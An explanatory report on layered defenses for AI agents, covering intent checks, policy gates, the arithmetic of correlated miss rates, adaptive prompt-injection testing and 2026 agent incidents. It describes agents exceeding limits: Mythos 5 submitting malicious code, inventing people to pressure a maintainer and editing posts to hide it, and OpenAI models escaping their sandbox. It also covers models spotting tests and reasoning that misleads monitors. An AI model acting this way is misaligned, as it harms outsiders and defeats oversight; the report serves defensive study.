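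A prototype that Oracle published in 2026 checks an AI agent's calls against the user's intent, then company policy, then the ordinary permissions of Oracle's cloud. The software first verifies the user's identity and locks in the request, such as "Show me this month's sales report", with a time limit. If the agent tries to delete the report, the intent check blocks it, even though the user has permission to delete files. If the agent tries to read another team's private report, the intent check may let it through because the user asked for a report, but Open Policy Agent then applies company policy and blocks it.

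Running the intent check first gives investigators a better record. If the permission check runs first and refuses a deletion, the log shows only a denied permission, which could be a mistake by the agent. A log entry showing that the agent tried to delete a file when the user only wanted to see it is much stronger evidence of hijacking. A retailer that checks permissions first can get the same evidence by running the intent check on blocked calls afterward, when nobody is waiting.

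Checking permissions first saves little money when they rule out few calls. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) paid an average of $0.22 per decision when language models did the judging, and nothing for model use when fixed rules did the judging. At $0.22 per decision, if the refund agent makes 1,000 calls a day and permissions rule out 20 of them, checking permissions first saves $4.40 of the $220 daily cost.

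SafeHarness saves more by sending only some calls to a judge model. A rule engine gives each call a risk score between 0 and 1. Calls below 0.3 run without a model check, and calls at 0.7 or above fail immediately. The judge model labels the calls in between safe, uncertain or unsafe. Uncertain calls go through another prompt to determine whether they more likely came from the user's intent or from an injection.

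The shortcut weakens the design for the refund agent. An ordinary $149 refund would probably get a low score even if it was for the wrong order, so it would never reach the judge, and the rule engine would be the only check. The retailer should send every refund to the intent checker whatever its score.

Some steps have to come late, whatever the order of the others. The policy engine should reserve a refund's amount against the daily limit only after the other checks have passed, or blocked refunds will use up the limit. Software also has to confirm just before execution that the call about to run is the one that was approved. In an early version of Jing's system, the gate checked the description of an action but not the file that would carry it out. In two of seven test variants, an attacker could change the file after approval and delete a decoy. Jing then tied each approval to a fingerprint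 of the exact file, and the attack failed in all seven variants.

### How one layer warns another

The anomaly alert in the grinder example was useful mainly because it changed what the policy engine allowed. A retailer might connect its layers like this:

| What one layer notices | Which layer reacts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A session's anomaly score passes 8 | Fixed rules | Every further refund in that session needs approval |
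| A filter flags text in a ticket | Intent evaluation | A stricter check reviews the next calls, even low-risk ones |
| A request for the fake customer record | Identity and containment | The token service revokes the agent's tokens and those of its sub-agents |

The messages can use existing channels. For example, an AuthZEN request can include the anomaly score in the same context field as the day's refund total.

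SafeHarness connects its layers in similar ways. When its input filter marks text as untrusted, the next action must go to the judge model. If the judge classifies an action as unsafe, the system lowers the agent's tool access by one level. If the judge attributes the action to an injection, the system also restores the latest checkpoint.

A layer can warn the others only about attacks it detects. By default, SafeHarness searches incoming text for known attack phrases and calls its model-based filter only when it finds one. A reworded instruction therefore gets past the filter without triggering the stricter check. Lin and colleagues offer a setting that sends all text to the model-based filter, which requires more model calls. The stricter check also lasts for just one action, so a harmless lookup right after the agent reads the ticket uses it up. Keeping the stricter check on until the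 ticket is closed would be safer for the refund agent.

Layers can also loosen together when they shouldn't. When SafeHarness restores a level of tool access after a run of safe actions, it also lowers the judge's scrutiny, so two layers loosen on the same weak evidence. It is sensible to let software tighten controls automatically but require a person to loosen them, at least for anything that moves money.

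### The arithmetic of joint failure

Layered defense is common advice, but hardly anyone calculates how much a layer adds, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The usual argument is that miss rates multiply. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

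P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here r is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the layers always miss the same attacks. For two layers that each miss 10%:

| Correlation r | Both miss | Attacks that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the extra layer still stops nearly half of the attacks that would otherwise get through, but it lets through more than five times as many as you would expect from multiplying the layers' miss rates.

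The formula assumes that both layers examine the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that real layers run in sequence, so a layer that rewrites the text changes the next layer's input. The correlation r can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If a rule layer misses 50% and a judge misses 10%, r is at most 0.33, even when the rules miss everything the judge misses.

A layer also adds no protection against a harm it can't detect. Its miss rate for that harm is 100%, so the formula gives the other layer's miss rate. For example, only the intent checker helps against a single refund on the wrong order. Chu similarly proves that a control in one part of an agent, such as its tools, can't detect an attack confined to another part, such as its memory.

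Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often real checks miss the same actions. Yang tested four language-model judges and a rule layer of 174 text patterns on 1,119 labeled agent actions, 560 of which a check should have blocked.

The rule layer missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, and one of the judges, a Claude Opus model, missed 10.5%. 1.3% got past both, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent. A smaller Claude model also missed 10.5%, but 5.2% got past both Claude judges, compared with an expected 1.1%. The correlation between the two judges' misses was about 0.43.

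Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would do equally well:

n = ln(share that all layers miss) / ln(geometric mean of their miss rates)

For the two Claude judges this gives 1.3. If a request for human review counts as a miss, the results are:

| Combination | Independent layers it is worth |
|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| All four judges | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.9 to 2.1 |
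| Rule layer and all four judges | 2.8, based on only two joint misses |

How well a layer performed alone was a poor guide to how much it added to a combination. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught no action that any group of three judges had missed.

The rule layer still can't replace a judge. It missed 53% of 87 harmful actions from an area the rules weren't written for. Yang also didn't prove that rules and judges are independent, because the sample was too small to rule out a moderate link. On another research team's set of risky commands, every check missed most cases, and the misses of rules and judges overlapped. Yang's attackers also didn't adapt to the checks, which a later section discusses.

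The results also depend on what happens when a check escalates an action for human review. One judge escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a person would have caught all 47 and 9.8% if nobody reviewed them. The higher figure is the realistic one for an agent that runs overnight.

### Why layers miss the same things

Some attacks are harder to stop than others, and that alone makes layers fail together. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess overlap to difficulty, depending on how one measures it. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar pattern in seven safeguards around an older chat model, where some harmful requests got past almost all of them. Accounting for this removed 71% of the correlation among the six safeguards that were not dedicated guard models.

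Related models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlapped more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between more accurate models. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a test of 17 models that answer questions about images, errors correlated at 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families. Because of this correlation, the 17 models together were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

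Adding a judge from another company may therefore help only a little. When Yang added one from DeepSeek, its misses overlapped with those of the Claude and GPT judges about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with each other. Adding a different kind of mechanism, such as a fixed rule, helped far more.

Layers that read the same poisoned text can also fail together. If the agent, the intent checker and the model that reviews the logs all read the white text in the ticket, one well-written lie may mislead all three. This is a reason to give the checker selected facts from the order database instead of the ticket text.

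The database can itself become the shared weakness, though. In the grinder example, the token's $149 limit and the policy engine's cap both come from the order record, so anyone who can change the record to $10,000 gets past both. The retailer could have the payment service compare each refund with the original card payment, which comes from a different source.

The most dangerous overlap is a shared administrator account. Suppose three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, so that together they miss 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the attacker controls an account that can edit the rules, turn off the alarms and issue tokens. The chance that an attack succeeds becomes:

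0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%

That is eleven times higher, and adding a fourth layer under the same account would hardly change it. Different people should administer the policy engine, the token service and the logs, and the agent should not have access to the accounts they use.

Jing's design assumes that the agent can't write to the gate, its policy file or its log. During one test with the sandbox switched off, two attacks reached the live system through an administrative network path and deleted a protected file. A separate check on that file detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file. Asking one agent to approve another's actions can fail similarly, because agents that can pass approvals to one another may in effect approve themselves.

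### False alarms add up

A harmful action has to get past every layer, but a harmless one needs only one mistaken layer to stop it. Suppose three checks each have a 1% false alarm rate, their errors are unrelated, and a task takes 50 calls. The chance of at least one interruption is:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 50) ≈ 78%

An ordinary refund takes four calls, so about 11% of refunds would trigger at least one false alarm. For false alarms to interrupt only one in ten 50-call tasks, each check would need a false alarm rate of about 0.07%.

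The checks interrupt fewer tasks when their false alarms overlap. If all three always raised false alarms on the same calls, they would interrupt about 40% of the tasks. Layers that fail for different reasons give better security but cause more interruptions.

A retailer could block a call only when at least two of the three checks flag it. False alarms would then interrupt about 1.5% of the 50-call tasks. But if each check misses 10% of harmful calls, the share that gets through rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, because an attacker has to fool only two checks instead of three. Checking only the calls that can do damage is usually better, as it was for anomaly alerts. With two such calls in 50, and any one check able to block them, false alarms interrupt about 6% of tasks.

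Testing layers separately can give a misleading estimate of their combined effect. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on harmless prompts chosen to provoke false refusals. The single-layer results gave an expected combined refusal rate of 60%, but the assembled system refused 83%.

### SafeHarness: four connected layers

Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness in April 2026 as a complete system. It filters incoming text, judges each proposed call, limits access to tools, and restores earlier states after an attack. They used 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a set of situations in which an agent could do harm, and ran each task without an attack and under five kinds of attack:

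- instructions hidden in the task description
- instructions hidden in what a tool returns
- altered tool descriptions
- invented conversation history in which the user appears to approve dangerous actions
- all four together

The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 in three designs: a single agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, an agent paired with a critic, and an agent that stores skills in memory and reuses them. For comparison, Lin and colleagues also ran each design with no protection, with safety instructions in the prompt, and with two simpler filtering systems. These are the averages with DeepSeek's reasoning mode off:

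| Agent design | Attack success: no protection | Safety instructions only | SafeHarness | Tasks completed: no protection | SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.2% | 38.7% | 26.4% | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| Agent and critic | 39.4% | 29.2% | 20.2% | 86.5% | 77.9% |
| Agent with stored skills | 60.9% | 53.0% | 38.0% | 95.3% | 95.1% |

The improvement was large, but between a fifth and two-fifths of attacks still succeeded. Safety instructions alone achieved a good part of the improvement for the first two designs and beat both filtering systems. Invented history was among the hardest attacks to stop, and it still succeeded 54% of the time against the agent with stored skills, down from 70%.

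Lin and colleagues attribute the drop in completed tasks for the agent and critic to SafeHarness blocking unsafe work, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. Their grader counts a sensible refusal as a completed task, so a lower figure means more runs ended without a useful response. Completion also fell from 81.5% to 69.5% when there was no attack. An added security layer may suit a single agent but disrupt two agents that review each other's work.

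The SafeHarness experiments never removed one layer at a time, so the results don't show which of the four layers matter or whether the warnings between them help. The confidence intervals come from resampling the tasks, with no repeated runs, so they leave out variation from one run to the next. The experiments used simulated tools. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, was both the judge inside SafeHarness and the grader of the results. If it wrongly considers a harmful action safe, it may approve the action and then mark the run as a success.

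### Separation of duties: four roles

Jing's study, from September 2026, is narrower but examines the parts of its system separately. It borrows an old accounting rule that whoever proposes a payment must not also approve it. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate with 17 fixed rules decides whether to approve it, an executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent can submit actions as structured records, so the gate doesn't have to interpret the text of a command. Each approval can be used only once.

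Jing wrote 313 test cases. They include 54 harmless tasks, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 dangerous ones in disguise, 31 attempts to alter or reuse an approval, and 32 deliberate breakdowns such as a missing policy file. The main results come from the 117 disguised attacks that could actually run:

| Version of the system | Disguised attacks permitted | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
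| Fixed rules on the command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full set of roles, structured records and log | 30.8% | 0% |
| Also a fingerprint check on the file before it runs | 30.8% | 0% |
| Also an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The entire last drop comes from the sandbox, which restricts what a command can do to the machine, so rewording the command doesn't help an attacker much. This fits Yang's finding that layers add the most protection when they work in different ways. The fingerprint check did nothing against disguised commands, but it raised the block rate for altered or reused approvals from 61% to 90%.

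All the false refusals came from a mismatch between two layers. The gate allowed work in the temporary folder and the workspace, while the sandbox allowed changes only in the current session's folder. Aligning the two lists would probably remove most of the false refusals without weakening security.

For comparison, Jing asked three models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, to judge 150 of the cases and told them to require approval for anything dangerous. They permitted 90% to 100% of the disguised attacks. Jing counted a decision to require approval as permission because an agent might approve its own request, so these are worst-case figures. Each model judged every case five times with random sampling turned off, and all five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases.

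The 7.7% comes from a software model of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, five had an effect, or 7.6%. But they weren't the five the model predicted, so the close agreement is partly luck. One of the five that had an effect silently deleted a file outside the workspace. In a cleaner test, Jing ran 88 attacks with the real sandbox on and off, and the sandbox stopped 45 that ran without it.

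The log lost about 10% of the entries when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31% when eight did. These losses could affect other layers, since an anomaly detector that relied on the log would have missed those events, most likely on busy days. Making the programs take turns stopped the losses, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

Neither study let attackers examine the defense and adapt to it, or measured how often its layers missed the same attacks. Neither followed an attack that builds up over several sessions, such as the forty lamp refunds. Jing's system has no model that judges intent and no learned baseline of normal behavior, so the study couldn't test how those would work with the gate and the sandbox. SafeHarness has counterparts to most of the retailer's layers, but its tests used invented tools and measured only attacks within a single task.

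## Testing a system that behaves differently on each run

Suppose the retailer runs the coffee-grinder ticket through its finished system, which pays out only the $149 owed. On the next run, the intent checker might accept the story about the crushed parcels. Jing, whose models often gave different answers to identical cases, concludes that a single run isn't enough to measure how a system behaves.

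### What a series of runs can establish

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a 95% chance in 300. An attacker can easily submit more tickets, so the chance of success over many tries matters more to the retailer than the chance on one.

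In practice, repeated attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security company Gray Swan on an older Anthropic model. Attackers got through 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have risen to 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Some attacks probably fail however often someone repeats them.

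An average attack success rate can hide weak spots. In July 2026, Anthropic reported on Claude Opus 5 as a coding agent. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. If every scenario had been equally weak, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of them. It did so in only 13, where its average success rate was about 1.7%, three times the overall rate.

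A test with no failures still leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n clean runs in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the retailer can be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. With 5,000 similar tickets a week, that could still mean 50 failures a week. It takes 30,000 clean runs to reach the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

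The runs also have to be independent, so 30 tickets repeated ten times each don't count as 300 separate tests. In a browser test by Anthropic, with auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Counting all 1,290 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the attack success rate, while counting scenarios gives 2.3%. The second figure is safer for a new scenario, because attempts on the same scenario have a lot in common.

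An upper bound on the attack success rate holds only for inputs like those in the test. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, which gives an upper bound of 1.5%. On a graphical interface, a single attempt against the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses a list of attacks that someone wrote in advance. In an adaptive test, the tester sees how the defense responds and changes the attack until it works or the budget runs out. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, measured the difference on 21 scenarios. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the attacker's first message, and 8.3% to 19.0% succeeded when the attacker had 15 rounds to adapt.

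The strength of the attacker matters too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios at Google DeepMind and had teams of AI agents attack seven models, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. An attack succeeded if the target made a particular tool call unrelated to the user's request. In their main comparison, attackers running on three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. With no failures in 100 scenarios, the formula gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320.

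Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the seven models. The other six resisted the same attacker in 1 to 10 of the 100 scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections outside the Gemini models and used mostly harmless goals. The results therefore measure whether a model follows a stranger's instructions, not how often a complete product causes damage.

### "The Attacker Moves Second"

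*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) is the best-known adaptive test. In it, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other institutions attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Ten guard against prompt injection or similar attempts to redirect a model. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, guard against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants harmful content.

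"The Attacker Moves Second" tested defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections using three kinds of automated attack and a competition with more than 500 human testers and $20,000 in prizes. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

| Approach | Defenses | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Special wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Repeat User Prompt, RPO | People beat every challenge in the competition, which covered the first two; RPO faced only automated attacks |
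| Training the model to resist | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | Success in every StruQ case tested; 96% for MetaSecAlign; 100% for Circuit Breakers |
| A separate model that scans text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check for manipulation | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

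MetaSecAlign reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. In a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded in 69%, while human testers together succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had advantages that the refund agent's attackers usually lack, such as the confidence score of the model scanning their text. Anthropic points out that real attackers often don't know what they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Ma and colleagues told their automated attacker only whether an attack had worked. The success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini was zero with fixed attacks and 28.0% with the automated attacker. That is well below 71%, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

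All 12 defenses depend on how a model processes text, and none limits the agent's actions with fixed rules. The results are therefore a reason to doubt the retailer's text filters and intent checker, but they have little relevance to its refund cap.

### What later tests found

Three of the 12 defenses, PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, did badly again in 2026. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, attacks on them had low success rates across 420 fixed cases, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases that they picked because they were vulnerable, so the 50.0% figure overstates the average.

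*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 leading undefended models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Defenses in ordinary code have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine configurations and more than 20,000 adaptive attacks meant to extract secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary code that checked each answer before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The formula gives a bound of 0.02% on the failure rate, but only for that attacker and those secrets. Code can recognize a known secret much more easily than an undeserved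 refund.

The security group LaunchSafe Research tested Progent, the policy system from an earlier section, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). It ran the whole experiment three times on a small open model:

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
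| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, possibly because its softer wording, meant to mislead the model that writes Progent's policies, also made the agent less likely to obey. LaunchSafe tried only one family of adaptive attacks, and none that used only tools the policy already allowed. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't cover the coffee-grinder customer, who needs only those tools.

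*MetaPI* (2026) found in November that no defense it tested was strong on both security and task completion. It also found that a GPT model acting as the attacker succeeded only 29% of the time because it often refused to write malicious instructions. A company that tests its defenses with such a model may mistake the attacker's refusals for good security.

### Measuring the whole design

Qu and colleagues complain that many agent defenses stack several mechanisms without defining what they should achieve together, which makes it hard to assess what they guarantee. The retailer could start with a claim it can test, such as "no more than $2,000 in undeserved refunds can go out in a day without a person's approval". It then needs five measurements:

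| Measure | How the retailer could test it |
|---|---|
| Loss if every model-based layer fails | Replace the agent with a script that requests the worst refunds it can, make the intent checker approve everything, and add up the payments |
| Harm that gets through | Run adaptive attacks on the complete system and add up the undeserved payments |
| Task completion | Run ordinary tickets with the controls on and off |
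| False stops | Count the ordinary tickets that any layer blocked, paused or sent to a person |
| Time to containment | Request the fake customer record at random times, including at night, and time the last call that any service accepts |

The first test takes little effort because nobody has to write a clever injection. Fixed rules give the same answer to the same call, so varying the script's calls matters more than repeating them. With $149 orders, the total payout should stop at $1,937. If the script gets more by sending ten requests at once, the retailer has found the flaw in running totals described earlier. A harsher version of the test also approves every request that reaches a person, since a tired supervisor might do the same.

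For the second test, the retailer should take the total from the payment service's log. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used as graders can make mistakes and that attackers can fool them. In the last test, the slowest responses matter most, because the loss in the exposure formula grows with every second of delay.

### Switching off one layer at a time

To see what a layer contributes, testers run the same attacks in a test environment, first with the full system and then with that layer switched off. Using identical attacks makes the comparison much more precise. Jing tested the sandbox this way, and none of the 88 attacks succeeded with it on but failed with it off.

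If switching off a layer changes nothing, the layer may be useless, or another layer may be stopping the same failures. The payment token and the policy engine each block a $10,000 refund, so the refund goes through only if both are removed. The retailer should also switch off pairs of layers that are meant to back each other up. With five layers, there are five single removals and ten pairs to test, which is manageable.

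In Anthropic's browser test, auto mode cut successful attacks on Opus 5 from 3.70% to zero. Auto mode scans incoming tool results and checks outgoing calls, and Anthropic says an attack has to defeat both defenses independently. But the published figures only compare having both defenses on with having both off, so they don't show how much each one adds or whether they miss the same attacks.

Anthropic measured the scan separately in the coding test. The scan cut the rate of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, but only from 0.45% to 0.41% against Claude Mythos 5, so a layer that helps a lot with one model may do little for another.

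### Retesting after an update

Changing the model can greatly change how often attacks succeed. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. In the coding test, the rates were close, at 0.31% and 0.45%. A company that switched from Sonnet 5 to Mythos 5 based on the coding results could have raised the success rate of attacks on its browser agent about 30-fold. With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded against either model, which supports having layers that don't depend on the agent's own resistance.

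A system also needs retesting when its settings change. Opus 4.8 resisted coding attacks better with extended reasoning on, but browser attacks better with it off.

Small changes in the failure rate take many runs to detect. If an update doubles the rate from 1% to 2%, the retailer needs about 2,300 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic treats a rise from 0.39% to 0.43% in another of its tests as noise because the difference is one extra success in 2,800 attempts.

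The attacks used in testing also need updating. In Anthropic's coding test, the automated attacker had practiced on earlier models, so the results may understate what an attacker who practiced on Opus 5 could do. Fixed tests also become less useful over time, and Anthropic has retired a benchmark on which its models were already near the maximum score. The retailer could run its fixed tests after every change to a model, prompt or tool, because they are cheap and their results are easy to compare. It could pay for a new round of adaptive testing whenever the model changes.

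### Models that recognize a test

All these measurements assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic's 2025 model voiced suspicion or refused to answer in about 13% of test conversations, and generally behaved unusually well after noticing the test. When researchers suppressed internal signals linked to that suspicion, misbehavior increased in some cases, but the model remained at least as well behaved as its predecessors.

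Counting how often a model says it suspects a test isn't enough, since it can recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal signals could largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had only modest effects on its behavior. Opus 5 voiced suspicion less often than Sonnet 5. Anthropic couldn't explain why, and it found cases where Opus 5 was internally aware of being graded without saying so.

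The trend has since reversed again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Most of that improvement may be real, but some of it could come from the model suspecting a test, and the two percentages aren't enough to determine how much.

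If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, more runs don't remove the bias, because every run shares it. The retailer can make its test environment look like the real one, with real past tickets, ordinary names and a normal workload, and then check whether the agent's refund rate and sequence of calls match those in the live logs. It can also add harmless test tickets to the live queue. The policy engine and the token service apply the same rules whether or not the model detects a test, so this bias least affects the loss measured with every model-based layer switched off.

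## What the incidents of 2026 show about each layer

Most of the serious agent incidents disclosed in 2026 happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a practice network. The testers had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so the agents had fewer layers of security than a careful company would use.

An agent can exceed its authority by using access it already has for something nobody approved, or escape containment by gaining access that a barrier was supposed to deny. Better isolation helps only against escapes. The refund agent exceeds its authority whenever it refunds the wrong order, and it can do that from inside a perfect sandbox.

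The incidents differed in how the models got internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gave its agents access on purpose. OpenAI's agents weren't supposed to have it and got it themselves. Anthropic's models had it by accident because, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside supplier's test environment was misconfigured, so there was no barrier for the models to break.

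### Authority exceeded inside an intact sandbox

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked practice networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between July 25 and July 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a matching count for Mythos 5, with unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

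In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

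The sandbox of virtual machines kept the agents isolated from AISI's other systems, and none of them tried to break out. But AISI hadn't limited what they could send to the outside. The connection it had opened so that agents could download tools also let them create accounts, post messages and send files. A rule that allowed only downloads from a list of sites would probably have served the purpose. A limited identity wouldn't have helped much, since Mythos 5 signed up for new identities.

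AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't previously seen a need to. In several runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains the behavior, because in some runs an agent did the same with correct instructions.

The runs weren't fully separate from one another either. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Deleting each environment after use doesn't remove notes an agent left outside it.

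AISI's security team noticed the incident on July 28 because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, so containment was fast. But detection took up to three days and came from general network monitoring that wasn't designed to watch the test. An agent using an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

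AISI is adding finer network controls to its practice networks, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test. Staff must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. They will also check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

### What the follow-up found about intent

In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examined why the model had acted as it did. The technical report behind it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), has the most useful evidence so far on what an intent checker could and couldn't have caught.

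Long tasks exceed a model's context, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the results of its tool calls, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

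After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. A further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples. Instructions clearly have some effect, but that rate is far too high for them to serve as a boundary. The test was somewhat harsh, since an operator would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, not in a summary of earlier work.

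Six of the seven models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This suggests that a separate check can work even if it uses the same model as the agent, because the model judges an action better when it isn't in the middle of the task. The wording of the check matters, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

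The checker also needs evidence from a source other than the agent. Without the additions, Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave poor reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that let the model carry on, which they call motivated reasoning.

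Such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its offline monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident, because the model's explanation seemed to justify what it did. This finding supports Claude Code's practice of withholding the agent's explanations from its checker, and raises a concern about AlignmentCheck, which reads them.

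The researchers then placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and Opus 5 in 1%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The newest Claude models suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fake.

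When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't go through with an attack, the main reason found in their reasoning was a practical obstacle. In one run, a blocked email connection and a CAPTCHA kept Mythos 5 from opening an account. Ordinary barriers stopped attacks that the models' own judgment didn't, but a more capable model may get past them.

### Isolation that failed, and isolation that was never there

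The OpenAI incident was a real escape. According to OpenAI's August account, several models were taking cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, and the main one was an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. The models used unauthorized communication channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and got into outside systems, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data.

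OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity inside the company's own systems on July 19, but only after the models had got out. OpenAI halted the tests and, a day later, connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face.

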